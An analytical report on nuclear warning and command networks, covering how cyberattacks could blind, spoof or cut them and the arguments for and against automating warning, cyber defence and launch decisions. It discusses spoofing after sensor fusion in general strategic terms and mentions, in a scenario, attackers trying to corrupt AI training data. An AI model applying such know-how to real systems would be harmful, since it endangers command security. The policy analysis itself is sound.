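# Cyberattack on Nuclear Warning and Command Networks: Arguments For and Against Automation

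## How nuclear warning and command work, and where a cyberattack could strike

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, centres, links, procedures and people through which a state's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The American network has perhaps 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must meet a requirement that Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, give as "always/never": the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. These two demands conflict, because each lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also jam and block an authorized one.

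Much of this network is old, and the Pentagon is replacing it with digital equipment. Any part that runs on software gives a hostile state something to tamper with. Some analysts want a faster and more automatic response, so that an attack on the network cannot prevent retaliation. Others expect automation to give the attacker more to corrupt and to remove the people who might notice. Who is right depends a good deal on how the minutes between launch and impact are used, and on who can check what at each step. The American system is the best documented, so this section follows a single warning through it.

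### From a heat plume to the president

Early warning means detecting and assessing a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. It begins with the US Space Force's infrared satellites, which scan the whole surface of the Earth for the large plumes of heat from ballistic missile engines. The satellites send their data to ground stations for processing, and the stations forward the result to three places: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning organization in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025).

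A 2011 Strategic Command instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking a real event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from an event's location and heading whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means getting the result to the command centres, by computer or by voice. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, but Hayes judges that the basic design still holds.

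Ground radars track the missiles later, in the middle of their flight. The radars, at five sites in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, estimate where the missiles came from and where they will land.

Meanwhile, the duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command give their commanders an initial report on how confident they are that the attack is real. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a conference that starts with advisers, then adds more senior people, and brings in the president last, if at all. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would bring the president in at once. The head of Strategic Command would then probably go through the strike options. Any of the other advisers might be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore all of them.

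### From the president to the missile

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and no one else has to agree. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. The president picks a plan and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The Command Center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons.

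Missile crews compare the authentication codes with those on a sealed card from their own safe. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The keys of two crews are enough to fire, so the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused, and nobody could call the missiles back.

The network has backups in case it is damaged. Two kinds of aircraft can take over from the ground command centres, and one kind can launch the land-based missiles itself. For submarines, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites. Their signals penetrate some way into seawater but carry messages in only one direction.

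Knight-Boyle points out, in discussing unlawful orders, that launch crews have practically no information about why an order came. This also matters for false warnings, because a crew can confirm that an order is genuine but not that the warning behind it was. Someone higher up would have to notice a faked attack, whether in a warning centre, at the Pentagon, at Strategic Command or wherever the president is.

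### Where the thirty minutes go

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Published timings for the steps between launch and impact are given below.

| Step | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost at once; "within minutes" in a more cautious account | Knight-Boyle; Cortino and Murphy |
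| Radars pick up a land-based missile | About 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it started | Knight-Boyle |
| President takes in the information and decides | Less than 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Command Center sends the order | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| US land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the order arrives | Knight-Boyle |
| US submarine missiles are ready | About 15 minutes after the order arrives | Knight-Boyle |

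The launch figures appear in several publications but come largely from one person, the command-and-control specialist Bruce Blair, so these publications do not independently confirm them.

Sending a launch order takes one minute and firing the missiles takes two, so the president has to give the order by about minute 27 for the land-based missiles to leave before a 30-minute attack lands. Radar data arrive around minute 10, which leaves about 17 minutes to assess the data, assemble the conference, brief the president and reach a decision. If the incoming missile takes only 15 minutes, everything from detection to the president's order has to fit into 12 minutes.

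Decision time is the time a leader has between a credible warning and the last moment at which an order could still take effect before impact. The usual estimate is under ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* allows for a briefing of less than a minute. Most of the difference between the estimates probably comes from how much checking each author assumes before the president's decision time begins. If so, the lower estimate is the better guide to a crisis in which officials doubt the network itself.

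This schedule matters only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* describes it as a leftover from the Cold War, since most American nuclear weapons are now on submarines at sea that such an attack could not reach. Defenders of the option to launch promptly, whose case the Congressional Research Service also records, reply that the president can still wait for better information and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. But a president who waits needs a command network that survives the first explosions. The Service ranks damage to that network above the loss of weapons as a reason for wanting to respond early, so the network's fragility adds to the pressure to decide quickly.

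### Two errors and a second sensor

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). Haste can turn either error into a disaster. The president might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack, and a Carnegie Endowment paper (2019) calls both risks unacceptable. It proposes a standing option to order a delayed response, which it calls "decide under attack".

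Reducing missed launches tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. A sensor set to react to faint signals will detect more launches, but it will also mistake sunlight for a launch more often. In the instruction that Hayes analysed, Strategic Command's planners treat this balance as adjustable and concede that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". They set it differently for different users. Commanders in a theatre of war face missiles with very short flights, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In a crisis, a site commander there may suspend the peacetime rule that an operator must act twice before a warning message goes out. Warning of an attack on the homeland has to meet a much stricter standard, because a president may respond with nuclear weapons.

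The main protection against a false alarm is independent confirmation from a second source that works on a different physical principle. The term for this in American documents is dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects echoes from solid objects, so solar glare can mislead the satellite without producing a radar echo.

Public accounts differ on how strict this rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only after at least two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat. Knight-Boyle writes that the president may get the call within minutes of a launch and may decide before radars detect the missile. If radars need ten minutes to pick up a land-based missile, both accounts can be right only if the first call to the president comes before the formal alert. Knight-Boyle's account, which rests partly on interviews with former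 officials who worked in the system, is the safer one to assume, and it implies that the second sensor helps only if the president waits for it.

Coverage also has gaps. The 2011 instruction grades each type of sensor by how much of a threat area it covers, and 75 percent is enough for the top grade. A type of sensor with the top grade may therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

### Blinding, spoofing and cutting

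Blinding stops the collection or delivery of warning data. It targets the start of the warning chain: satellites, radars, the ground stations that process their signals and the lines to the warning centres. It causes a missed attack or, if only some sensors fail, a late warning. If the satellite data disappeared but the radars kept working, the first sign of a land-based missile would come at about minute 10 instead of minute 1, and officers would have no heat signature to compare with the radar track. Blinding can also cause a false alarm if officers mistake a sudden loss of data for the start of an attack.

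Spoofing inserts false data that the receiver takes for genuine. It targets the sensor feeds and the centres that merge them, and usually causes a false alarm, although false data showing an empty sky would lead to a missed attack. Checking one kind of sensor against another works well if the attacker has corrupted only one kind. It helps less after software has combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, because a false entry inserted after that point would appear to have been confirmed by both sensors. A forged order to the forces is harder to pass off because crews check the authentication codes.

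Cutting breaks the links between leaders, warning centres and forces. If the link from the warning centre to the president breaks, the result is a missed attack, because the warning does not reach the president. If the link from the president to the forces breaks, the order does not reach them, even if the warning was accurate and the decision sound. That is a failure of control, the "always" half of the requirement, and it could also delay an order to stop. The network's designers prepared for this kind of damage long ago. Hayes describes how the network sends each event report by two routes, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one that should survive an attack, while software at the receiving end deletes the duplicate. If the data lines or the warning centre's computers fail, operators pass the report on by voice in a fixed format.

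A cyberattack can reduce the part of the 30 minutes available for checking a warning, or make that time less useful. It doesn't shorten the missile's flight, as moving a submarine closer to the coast would. Blinding takes up time by delaying the first credible warning, and cutting does so while people look for another line. Spoofing makes the time less useful because people no longer trust the data. A duty officer who doubts the radar feed may spend four minutes on a comparison that settles nothing, and a president who hears that the data might be false has as many minutes as before but less reliable information on which to base a decision. Faster machines could win back some of the time lost to delay, but it is much less clear whether they could restore confidence in the data.

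The satellites and ground stations that would warn of an attack on the American homeland also serve theatre commanders in conventional wars. Saltini and colleagues call this kind of overlap entanglement. An intrusion meant to hamper a conventional campaign could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike to people inside the command network.

### Four things called automation

People who argue about automating the command network often have different functions in mind.

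Sensor data processing has been automated for decades. In the 1950s, the air-defence system SAGE linked warning centres and weapons through one of the first computer networks. According to Saltini and colleagues, software in the system that merges satellite and radar data now assesses threats and automatically generates an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold. Once a launch report comes in, software also calculates each weapon's path, point of impact and time to target. Analysts verify the results, but because time is short, they leave much of the calculation to computers. Saltini and colleagues expect newer AI methods to combine the data faster and produce fewer false positives.

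Automation can also be used to defend the network, by spotting intruders, shutting them out and routing messages around damage. The parallel routes that Hayes describes, already in place by 2011, are a simple form of this. Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well the command network would withstand a cyberattack, and in the defence act for 2024 it told the Pentagon to develop a "threat-driven cyber defense construct". The Congressional Research Service lists both duties but does not say how much of the work software does unattended. Saltini and colleagues argue that humans cannot redirect traffic at machine speed while an adversary is interfering with it, and they see this as a natural use for AI.

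To help advise the leader, command centres such as those at Strategic Command and NORAD already have software that sets out options and their consequences. It is less clear whether they also use recent AI. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernizing the network and that human judgement would remain final. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that AI is already being integrated, but their evidence is indirect. It consists of official statements of intent and research partnerships between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories, neither of which establishes that officers on duty have such a tool.

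The last meaning is an automated response, a system that selects or orders a nuclear strike under preset conditions without a fresh decision by a leader. American policy rules this out. The government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take or approve a decision before it has effect. The promise covers all actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, which surely includes warning assessments. Congress wrote a related statement of policy into the defence act for 2025. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to any of these commitments. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to secure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

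In the United States, software already composes the authenticated launch message after the president has decided to launch. This comes close to automating the decision itself, but it only speeds up an order the president has made. Loose use of the term "automated launch" tends to blur this distinction.

### What is public about Russia and China

Much less is known about the other two large systems. The online inventory *Early warning* lists working Russian radars at eleven sites in 2026, one of them in Belarus. Satellite data go to two command centres, one in western Russia and one in the far east, and from there to a centre at Solnechnogorsk.

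Sources disagree about how many of the satellites work. The inventory lists four that may have been operational in January 2026. Four could in principle cover all likely launch areas continuously, although reliable detection would probably take ten. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reports a lower count by Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, who found only one working satellite. His count deserves more weight because it is based on observations of the orbits, while the inventory lists its four only as possibly operational. If he is right, Russia depends on radars alone for much of the time, and then lacks both the earliest minutes of warning and the second physical principle, even without a cyberattack.

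Most public information about China's warning system comes from the Pentagon. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the new details. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars "probably can corroborate" the alert in time for China to launch a counterstrike before impact. Korda concludes that, if this is accurate, China is building the same kind of independent confirmation that the United States and Russia rely on. These estimates are cautiously worded and come from a rival government.

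The Russian and Chinese material covers little beyond the command centre. It leaves open who would join the leader's conference, how many minutes the leader would have and how crews would check an order. Conclusions about automation drawn from the American chain may therefore apply poorly to Russia or China.

### Three positions

Advocates of an automated response argue that if an attack could deprive leaders of warning data or cut off their communications, deterrence needs a system that can order retaliation without them. Others would automate the analysis of warning data and the defence of the network, where speed matters most, but leave the launch decision to a person. Critics of both positions argue that every automated function enlarges the attack surface (the points where an attacker could enter the system or influence what it does) and removes people who might have noticed that something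 was wrong.

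## The case for an automated response

Submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack on the United States, but they could not retaliate unless someone was alive to give the order and could get it through. Advocates of an automated response want to close this gap by settling the order beforehand. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A cyberattack, perhaps combined with missiles aimed at command centres, could blind the warning system or cut the links to the forces just as a nuclear attack begins.
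2. An enemy who expects this may conclude that a first strike would go unanswered, and so be more tempted to launch one.
3. If the victim has fixed its response in advance, and machinery can carry it out without a leader, then breaking the network no longer prevents retaliation. The enemy loses the reason to try.

A brief outage of the command links would delay and weaken retaliation but not prevent it. If the links came back after an hour, many land-based missiles might be gone, but the submarines could still fire. To prevent retaliation altogether, an attacker would have to keep the links down or kill everyone authorized to order it. The argument for an automated response is therefore most plausible when a cyberattack accompanies a decapitation strike (an attack on the leadership).

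It is harder to judge how tempted an enemy would be to strike. An attacker that sees only a one-in-ten chance of retaliation still risks losing its cities, and hardly any political gain is worth that risk. But to a leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway, striking first looks like a way to limit the damage, especially when the other side's network is crippled.

The preset response also has to meet two conditions. The enemy must know about it and believe it would work, since a secret system cannot deter. Its sensors and its links to the weapons must also survive whatever broke the rest of the network, or the attacker could disable the response too.

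Hardly anyone has published an argument for an automated response that starts from cyberattack, and the best-known advocates start from missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, observe that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use. They mention that a state might hack an enemy's systems to stop it retaliating, but they count this among the dangers of automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect that a state which fears for its command network might move towards more automated launch, but they do not recommend it.

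### The argument from shrinking decision time

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that new weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond to an attack. Adam Lowther taught courses on the command network for the US Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin is a retired Air Force colonel. They point out that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and that missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer's figure of six minutes from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and take indirect routes around radar, so the warning may come late or never. Lowther and McGiffin also think an enemy might fire such missiles first, to destroy key points in the command network.

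Cyberattack plays a small part in the essay's argument, which has fast and stealthy missiles as its main premise and would hardly change if cyberattack were left out. The essay mentions it beside electromagnetic pulse as one cause of a degraded network, in a passage on how communications should shrink from a "thick line" of many channels to a "thin line" that still works after an attack. It also warns that leaders relying on a degraded network could face confusion and misinformation.

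Their scheme has three tasks: detect, decide and direct. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. The response would be fully automated, with the system acting on its own assessment of the incoming weapons rather than waiting for a nuclear explosion.

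Lowther and McGiffin weigh three alternatives:

- **Forces that can ride out a first strike.** Land-based missiles could move by road and rail, for example. The United States would have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it replied. It would also have to change a modernization plan whose expected cost was already $494 billion over ten years.
- **Striking first on intelligence of a coming attack.** This calls for better surveillance and a policy of pre-emption. They consider it antithetical to American values, but possibly more acceptable than the destruction of the country.
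- **Putting the enemy under the same time pressure.** The United States would place missiles near Russia and China in the hope of forcing negotiations, which is how they explain the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. If one power refused to take part, a race for first-strike advantage would follow.

Their support for the automated option is more hesitant than the title suggests. They write that the United States "may need" such a system. A program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practice nuclear war that way, so a system that learns may be far harder to build than a narrow one that picks from a fixed list. They expect AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", call its failures "numerous", and add that which path the country takes is not their primary concern. In March 2024 they returned to the subject in War on the Rocks with a firmer title, "America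 Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

An automated system that acts on warning data is itself vulnerable to cyberattack. Blinding would leave it with nothing to respond to, and spoofing might set it off. A trigger that responds only to actual nuclear explosions would be much harder to spoof, and the Soviet Union appears to have built one.

### Perimeter

Western writers often call Perimeter "Dead Hand". Much of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave in the early 1990s. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct how it worked.

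Perimeter was normally off, and the leadership would activate it in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one, the system checked for communications with the General Staff, the top of the military command. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, between 15 minutes and an hour depending on the account, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) says there were three. They were to launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

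The Soviet government kept all this secret from the Americans, and a system they didn't know about could not frighten them. According to the former officers, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning feels pressure to fire his weapons before they are destroyed ("use or lose"). If he trusts Perimeter, he can wait, because the country can retaliate even if he is killed.

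At least for cyberattack, this is a better argument for automation than deterrence, because it holds even if the enemy knows nothing about the system. It also addresses the situation a hacked network is most likely to produce, a warning that nobody can confirm or dismiss. But automation creates the risk of a new kind of false alarm. A single accidental or terrorist explosion during a communications failure would satisfy both of Perimeter's conditions, even if the failure had nothing to do with an attack. The officers in the bunker would then be the last safeguard, and they would know almost nothing about what had happened.

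Sources disagree about whether Perimeter, the Soviet dead-hand system, entered service and how automatic it was. Two former Soviet officials said in interviews that the country had investigated a dead-hand system, and perhaps developed it, but never put it into service. Horowitz and colleagues note that the two men may have meant a fully automatic version, and that several other sources confirm an active system without making clear how automatic it was. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable, which is hard to reconcile with accounts of a human crew. Lowther and McGiffin quote the journalist David Hoffman's description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. That could well be true of the rockets and the codes even if people controlled the step before. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic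 Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has said that the system has been improved and still functions.

The best-supported account of Perimeter includes a human crew. If it is correct, the main historical precedent for an automated response left the final act to a person. If leaders stopped responding, Perimeter automatically transferred their authority to officers who could still respond.

### Giving the authority to officers in advance

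Leaders can arrange the same transfer without sensors or software through pre-delegation, which authorizes lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. As in the automated scheme, the decision is made before the attack, so cutting off the president's communications does not prevent it from taking effect.

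Unlike a computer, a commander can hesitate at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this weakens the threat, because an enemy may hope that the commander will shrink from an act that brings destruction on his own country, whereas a computer weighs such costs only if someone has programmed it to. The ability to hesitate is also the main safety advantage of relying on a commander, who may notice that the stated conditions have come about in a way nobody foresaw.

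Delegation creates a risk that an officer will use the weapons without good cause. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government that fears a coup or distrusts its military elite may find automation attractive for this reason, since it keeps control among a few trusted people. A state could therefore prefer automation for reasons unrelated to speed or cyberattack.

Pre-delegating launch authority to commanders would achieve most of what automation would if an attack cut communications. It would do little against spoofing, because a deceived commander with launch authority is as dangerous as a deceived president, and there would be more such commanders. Automation adds a response when no authorized person is alive or able to act in time. The case for preferring a machine to an officer depends on how likely that is. American aircraft can already take over from the ground command centres,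 so only an unusually thorough attack would create that situation.

### Which states have most reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that states unsure of their ability to retaliate are more likely to accept risky forms of autonomy. A state whose forces would survive a first strike would lose time and some weapons if it missed an attack, but a more vulnerable state could lose its whole deterrent. The vulnerable state may therefore see a system that sometimes errs towards launching as the smaller risk. Horowitz and colleagues expect the United States to keep human control, and insecure states to be more willing to automate early warning, the choice of targets or the launch itself.

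The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Perimeter is almost the only historical case that supports it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), similarly warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or to adopt launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land. If these forecasts are right, hacking into a rival's command network could make the rival more willing to automate.

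China is the case analysts discuss most. It has long kept a small arsenal and promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on weapons that survive an attack or are launched in time. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials fear a sudden strike that their sensors would fail to detect. They worry more about missing a real attack, while American officials worry first about false alarms. This contrast comes from 2018 research by Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy. According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), she analysed 904 Chinese technical writings on AI and found that the writers were mainly concerned with preventing missed attacks.

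More recent Chinese sources also stress speed. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, calls for rapid response and for land-based missiles on high alert, with very little about false alarms. Richter and Tom also cite public praise in 2025 for an official at a Rocket Force research academy who had removed security measures because they slowed command. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that a government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. She also cites an American study that concluded that nuclear orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units. That would save time but presumably leave fewer people in between who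 could act if the link failed.

None of this shows that China supports automated launch. In 2021 an expert writing in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman summarizes, offers a different remedy for the instability that AI may cause: missile silos strong enough to withstand a first strike. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China maintains an automated retaliation system, and expect it to look for technical ways to filter out false alarms without slowing the response. Technical papers are weak evidence of launch policy, since they show what engineers are working on. But China's official position has become a little less definite. Its 2024 agreement with the United States was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Saalman notes that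 the November 2025 white paper returned to an older, broader phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems".

### Would an enemy believe it?

An automated response deters an enemy only if it changes what the enemy expects. Schwartz and Horowitz tested something close to this on samples of the British public (800 people in 2023 and about 1,060 in 2024) and on 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024.

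All respondents read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. In the basic version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces and does not mention nuclear weapons. In a second version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. A third version adds that an AI system will launch the weapon automatically if Russian early warning detects the attack. In both nuclear versions, British and American intelligence confirm that the order is real. Each member of the public read the basic version and one of the nuclear ones, and the parliamentarians read all three. Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and said whether they would support NATO doing so.

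Automation made the threat more believable to the public. In the first sample, the estimated chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), puts the effect at over 13 points, a figure that probably comes from the larger second sample. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line also rose in the first sample, from 10.9 to 20 percent. The second survey used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, and the effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

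The parliamentarians' average answers were as follows.

| Question | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The parliamentarians did not find the automated threat meaningfully more believable (38.5 versus 39.1 percent), yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented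 automated system would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

These results support the case for an automated response only indirectly. In the scenario, Putin threatens to start a nuclear war over a conventional one, and the doubt is whether he would be willing to do it. After a cyberattack, the enemy would doubt whether the victim was still able to retaliate. Few people question a country's willingness to answer a nuclear attack on its own cities, so automation can do less to strengthen belief in that willingness. The experiment did not measure beliefs about ability.

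The survey also told respondents that the system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and software is hard to show to an enemy. Horowitz and colleagues compare a secret or unprovable system to a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, in which one driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other to see. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz add that no state would share the source code, in case the enemy found a flaw in it, and that states would be tempted to bluff if claiming to have such a system brought an advantage. They think partial belief might still make an enemy cautious. That is plausible, but a state could create partial belief with a rumour, without building the system.

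### Objections and replies

A month after the 2019 essay, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, attacked its main premise in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He argued that the new Russian weapons do little to shorten warning. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines near the coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades. The best reply is that the danger remains even if it is old, and O'Brien accepts that cruise missiles are hard to detect. But he is right that this does not show a recent collapse in decision time. The six-minute figure is for a type of missile that Lowther and McGiffin themselves described as still in development. An argument based on cyberattack would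 avoid this objection, because network disruption can use up the available minutes however fast the missiles fly.

O'Brien also argues that in a crisis an enemy will feed false data to the sensors, and that attacks on satellites and communications will cut off other data. Unlike a Go program, which always knows where the pieces are, a launch system would have to work from false and incomplete data. Defenders of automation can answer that humans would struggle with the same data, which O'Brien grants, and that a system like Perimeter relies on physical signs of an explosion. The second answer is good, but it applies to a different system from the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

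Michael Horowitz, interviewed by Field, raised the problem of training a warning algorithm. Algorithms learn from large sets of examples, but no nuclear-armed country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so this one would have to learn from simulations. A defender could reply that a system with fixed rules and a short list of approved options needs no training examples. But people would have to write those rules, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that human analysts may not know what the signs of a coming first strike would be. They add that rule-based systems often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

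Horowitz also fears a future without someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of five American missiles to be false. Advocates can reply that a president with six minutes may not have time for such judgement either. But Petrov made his judgement before the warning reached the leadership, and automating the president's decision would not require removing the officers who check the data. Lowther and McGiffin's scheme would require it, because it automates detection as well.

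O'Brien cites a statement in a 1970s IBM training document that a computer cannot be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Supporters of automation can reply that the president who approved the list of responses would be accountable for it. But he would be accountable for a rule, and someone would still have to answer for its use in circumstances he never saw.

The most serious objection to an automated system for the United States is that the country does not need one. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, can tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike implies that a first strike has already landed. They are right, but launching sooner would not stop the incoming warheads, so the automated system saves lives only if it deters the attack. A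 stronger answer is that surviving weapons are of no use if the network cannot carry the launch order to them.

O'Brien would deal with that by other means. He suggests mobile command posts, spare infrastructure, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air to stay up longer. He also mentions letters of last resort, written instructions that a submarine carries in case its government is destroyed. The command posts and the aircraft still rely on electronic links, and a cyberattack that reached the main network might reach those too. The letter doesn't depend on such links, but the submarine's commander must decide whether to open it based on the loss of contact and what little news he can get. He can take days to decide because his submarine is hidden and he doesn't have to fire before the enemy's missiles land.

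## The case for automating warning and cyber defence but not the launch decision

The view closest to official American policy is that machines should help keep the command network working, but the president should still decide whether to launch. Software would look for intruders, find open links and check sensors against each other. Advocates of an automated response, by contrast, expect the network to fail and want a machine to act once it has.

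The main argument for automating warning and cyber defence is that it saves time. Software can compare two data feeds or find a working communications line in seconds. If that saved three minutes for a president who has fewer than ten to decide, he could wait for radar data or bring another adviser into the call. Peter Hays (2026), a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, argues in *On the Precipice* that AI could make warning data clearer and so allow longer conferences with more people, provided that it is designed and operated well. He wrote the paper for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank.

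The consequences of error also differ. A false report of an intruder may waste a few hours of a technician's time, but a missile launched by mistake cannot be called back. Hays grades possible uses of AI along these lines. He rates equipment monitoring and maintenance planning as low risk, and message routing and sorting information for commanders as medium. His high-risk group includes strikes without human authorization and launch-on-warning decisions that rely on models nobody can inspect.

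A scenario in his paper illustrates the conditions the software would face. Cyberattackers have spent months mapping weak points in the command network and trying to corrupt AI training data when a crisis breaks out between Russia and NATO. American satellites detect heat that might come from missiles being prepared for launch, and a radar in Alaska records stronger echoes than usual over the Arctic. No missile has left the ground, and officers have to work out what the readings mean.

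### Finding intruders and rerouting messages

Blinding, spoofing and cutting can all begin with a computer intrusion, so catching intruders is the one task that helps against all three. Monitoring software models normal network traffic and flags departures from it. More advanced versions act on their own, for instance by isolating a suspect machine. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing autonomous agents of this kind to defend critical military networks, according to Hays.

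Some of this work now concerns the nuclear network directly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of nuclear work that is still progressing is AI for the cybersecurity of the command network. This is the clearest public sign that recent AI is entering the network itself, though it doesn't show how much of the software is in use and how much is still in development.

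Automatic defence can also backfire. If software cuts off a radar because its data look tampered with, but the data are genuine, the defender loses a working radar. A cautious design would mark the feed as suspect, keep showing it and tell the duty officer why. That takes a little more time, and it would be a poor choice for an ordinary office network, where shutting out an intruder quickly matters more than keeping one connection.

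Launch orders, like warning reports, already travel over several paths at once. To keep them moving when links are cut, Hays would add software that detects a jammed or broken link, reroutes the traffic and restores the connection faster than operators could. After a first strike, the software might find a path through equipment that nobody had planned to use.

So far, this has only been proposed for the nuclear network. The Air Force is developing something similar for conventional war, the Advanced Battle Management System, which relies on mesh networks, in which a message can take many routes. Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally made it part of nuclear operations.

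He also warns that rerouting software that looks for the fastest working path might leave a key decision-maker out of the conversation, and authority would then pass in practice to whoever remained connected. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the software change the route but never the list of people who must be on the call. Someone would still have to decide in advance how long the others should wait for a person the software can't reach.

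### Comparing many sensors

Warning data already pass through automatic filters, so people who want newer AI in the warning chain are asking for better filters. Hays traces them back to the first American missile-warning radars, designed in the 1950s.
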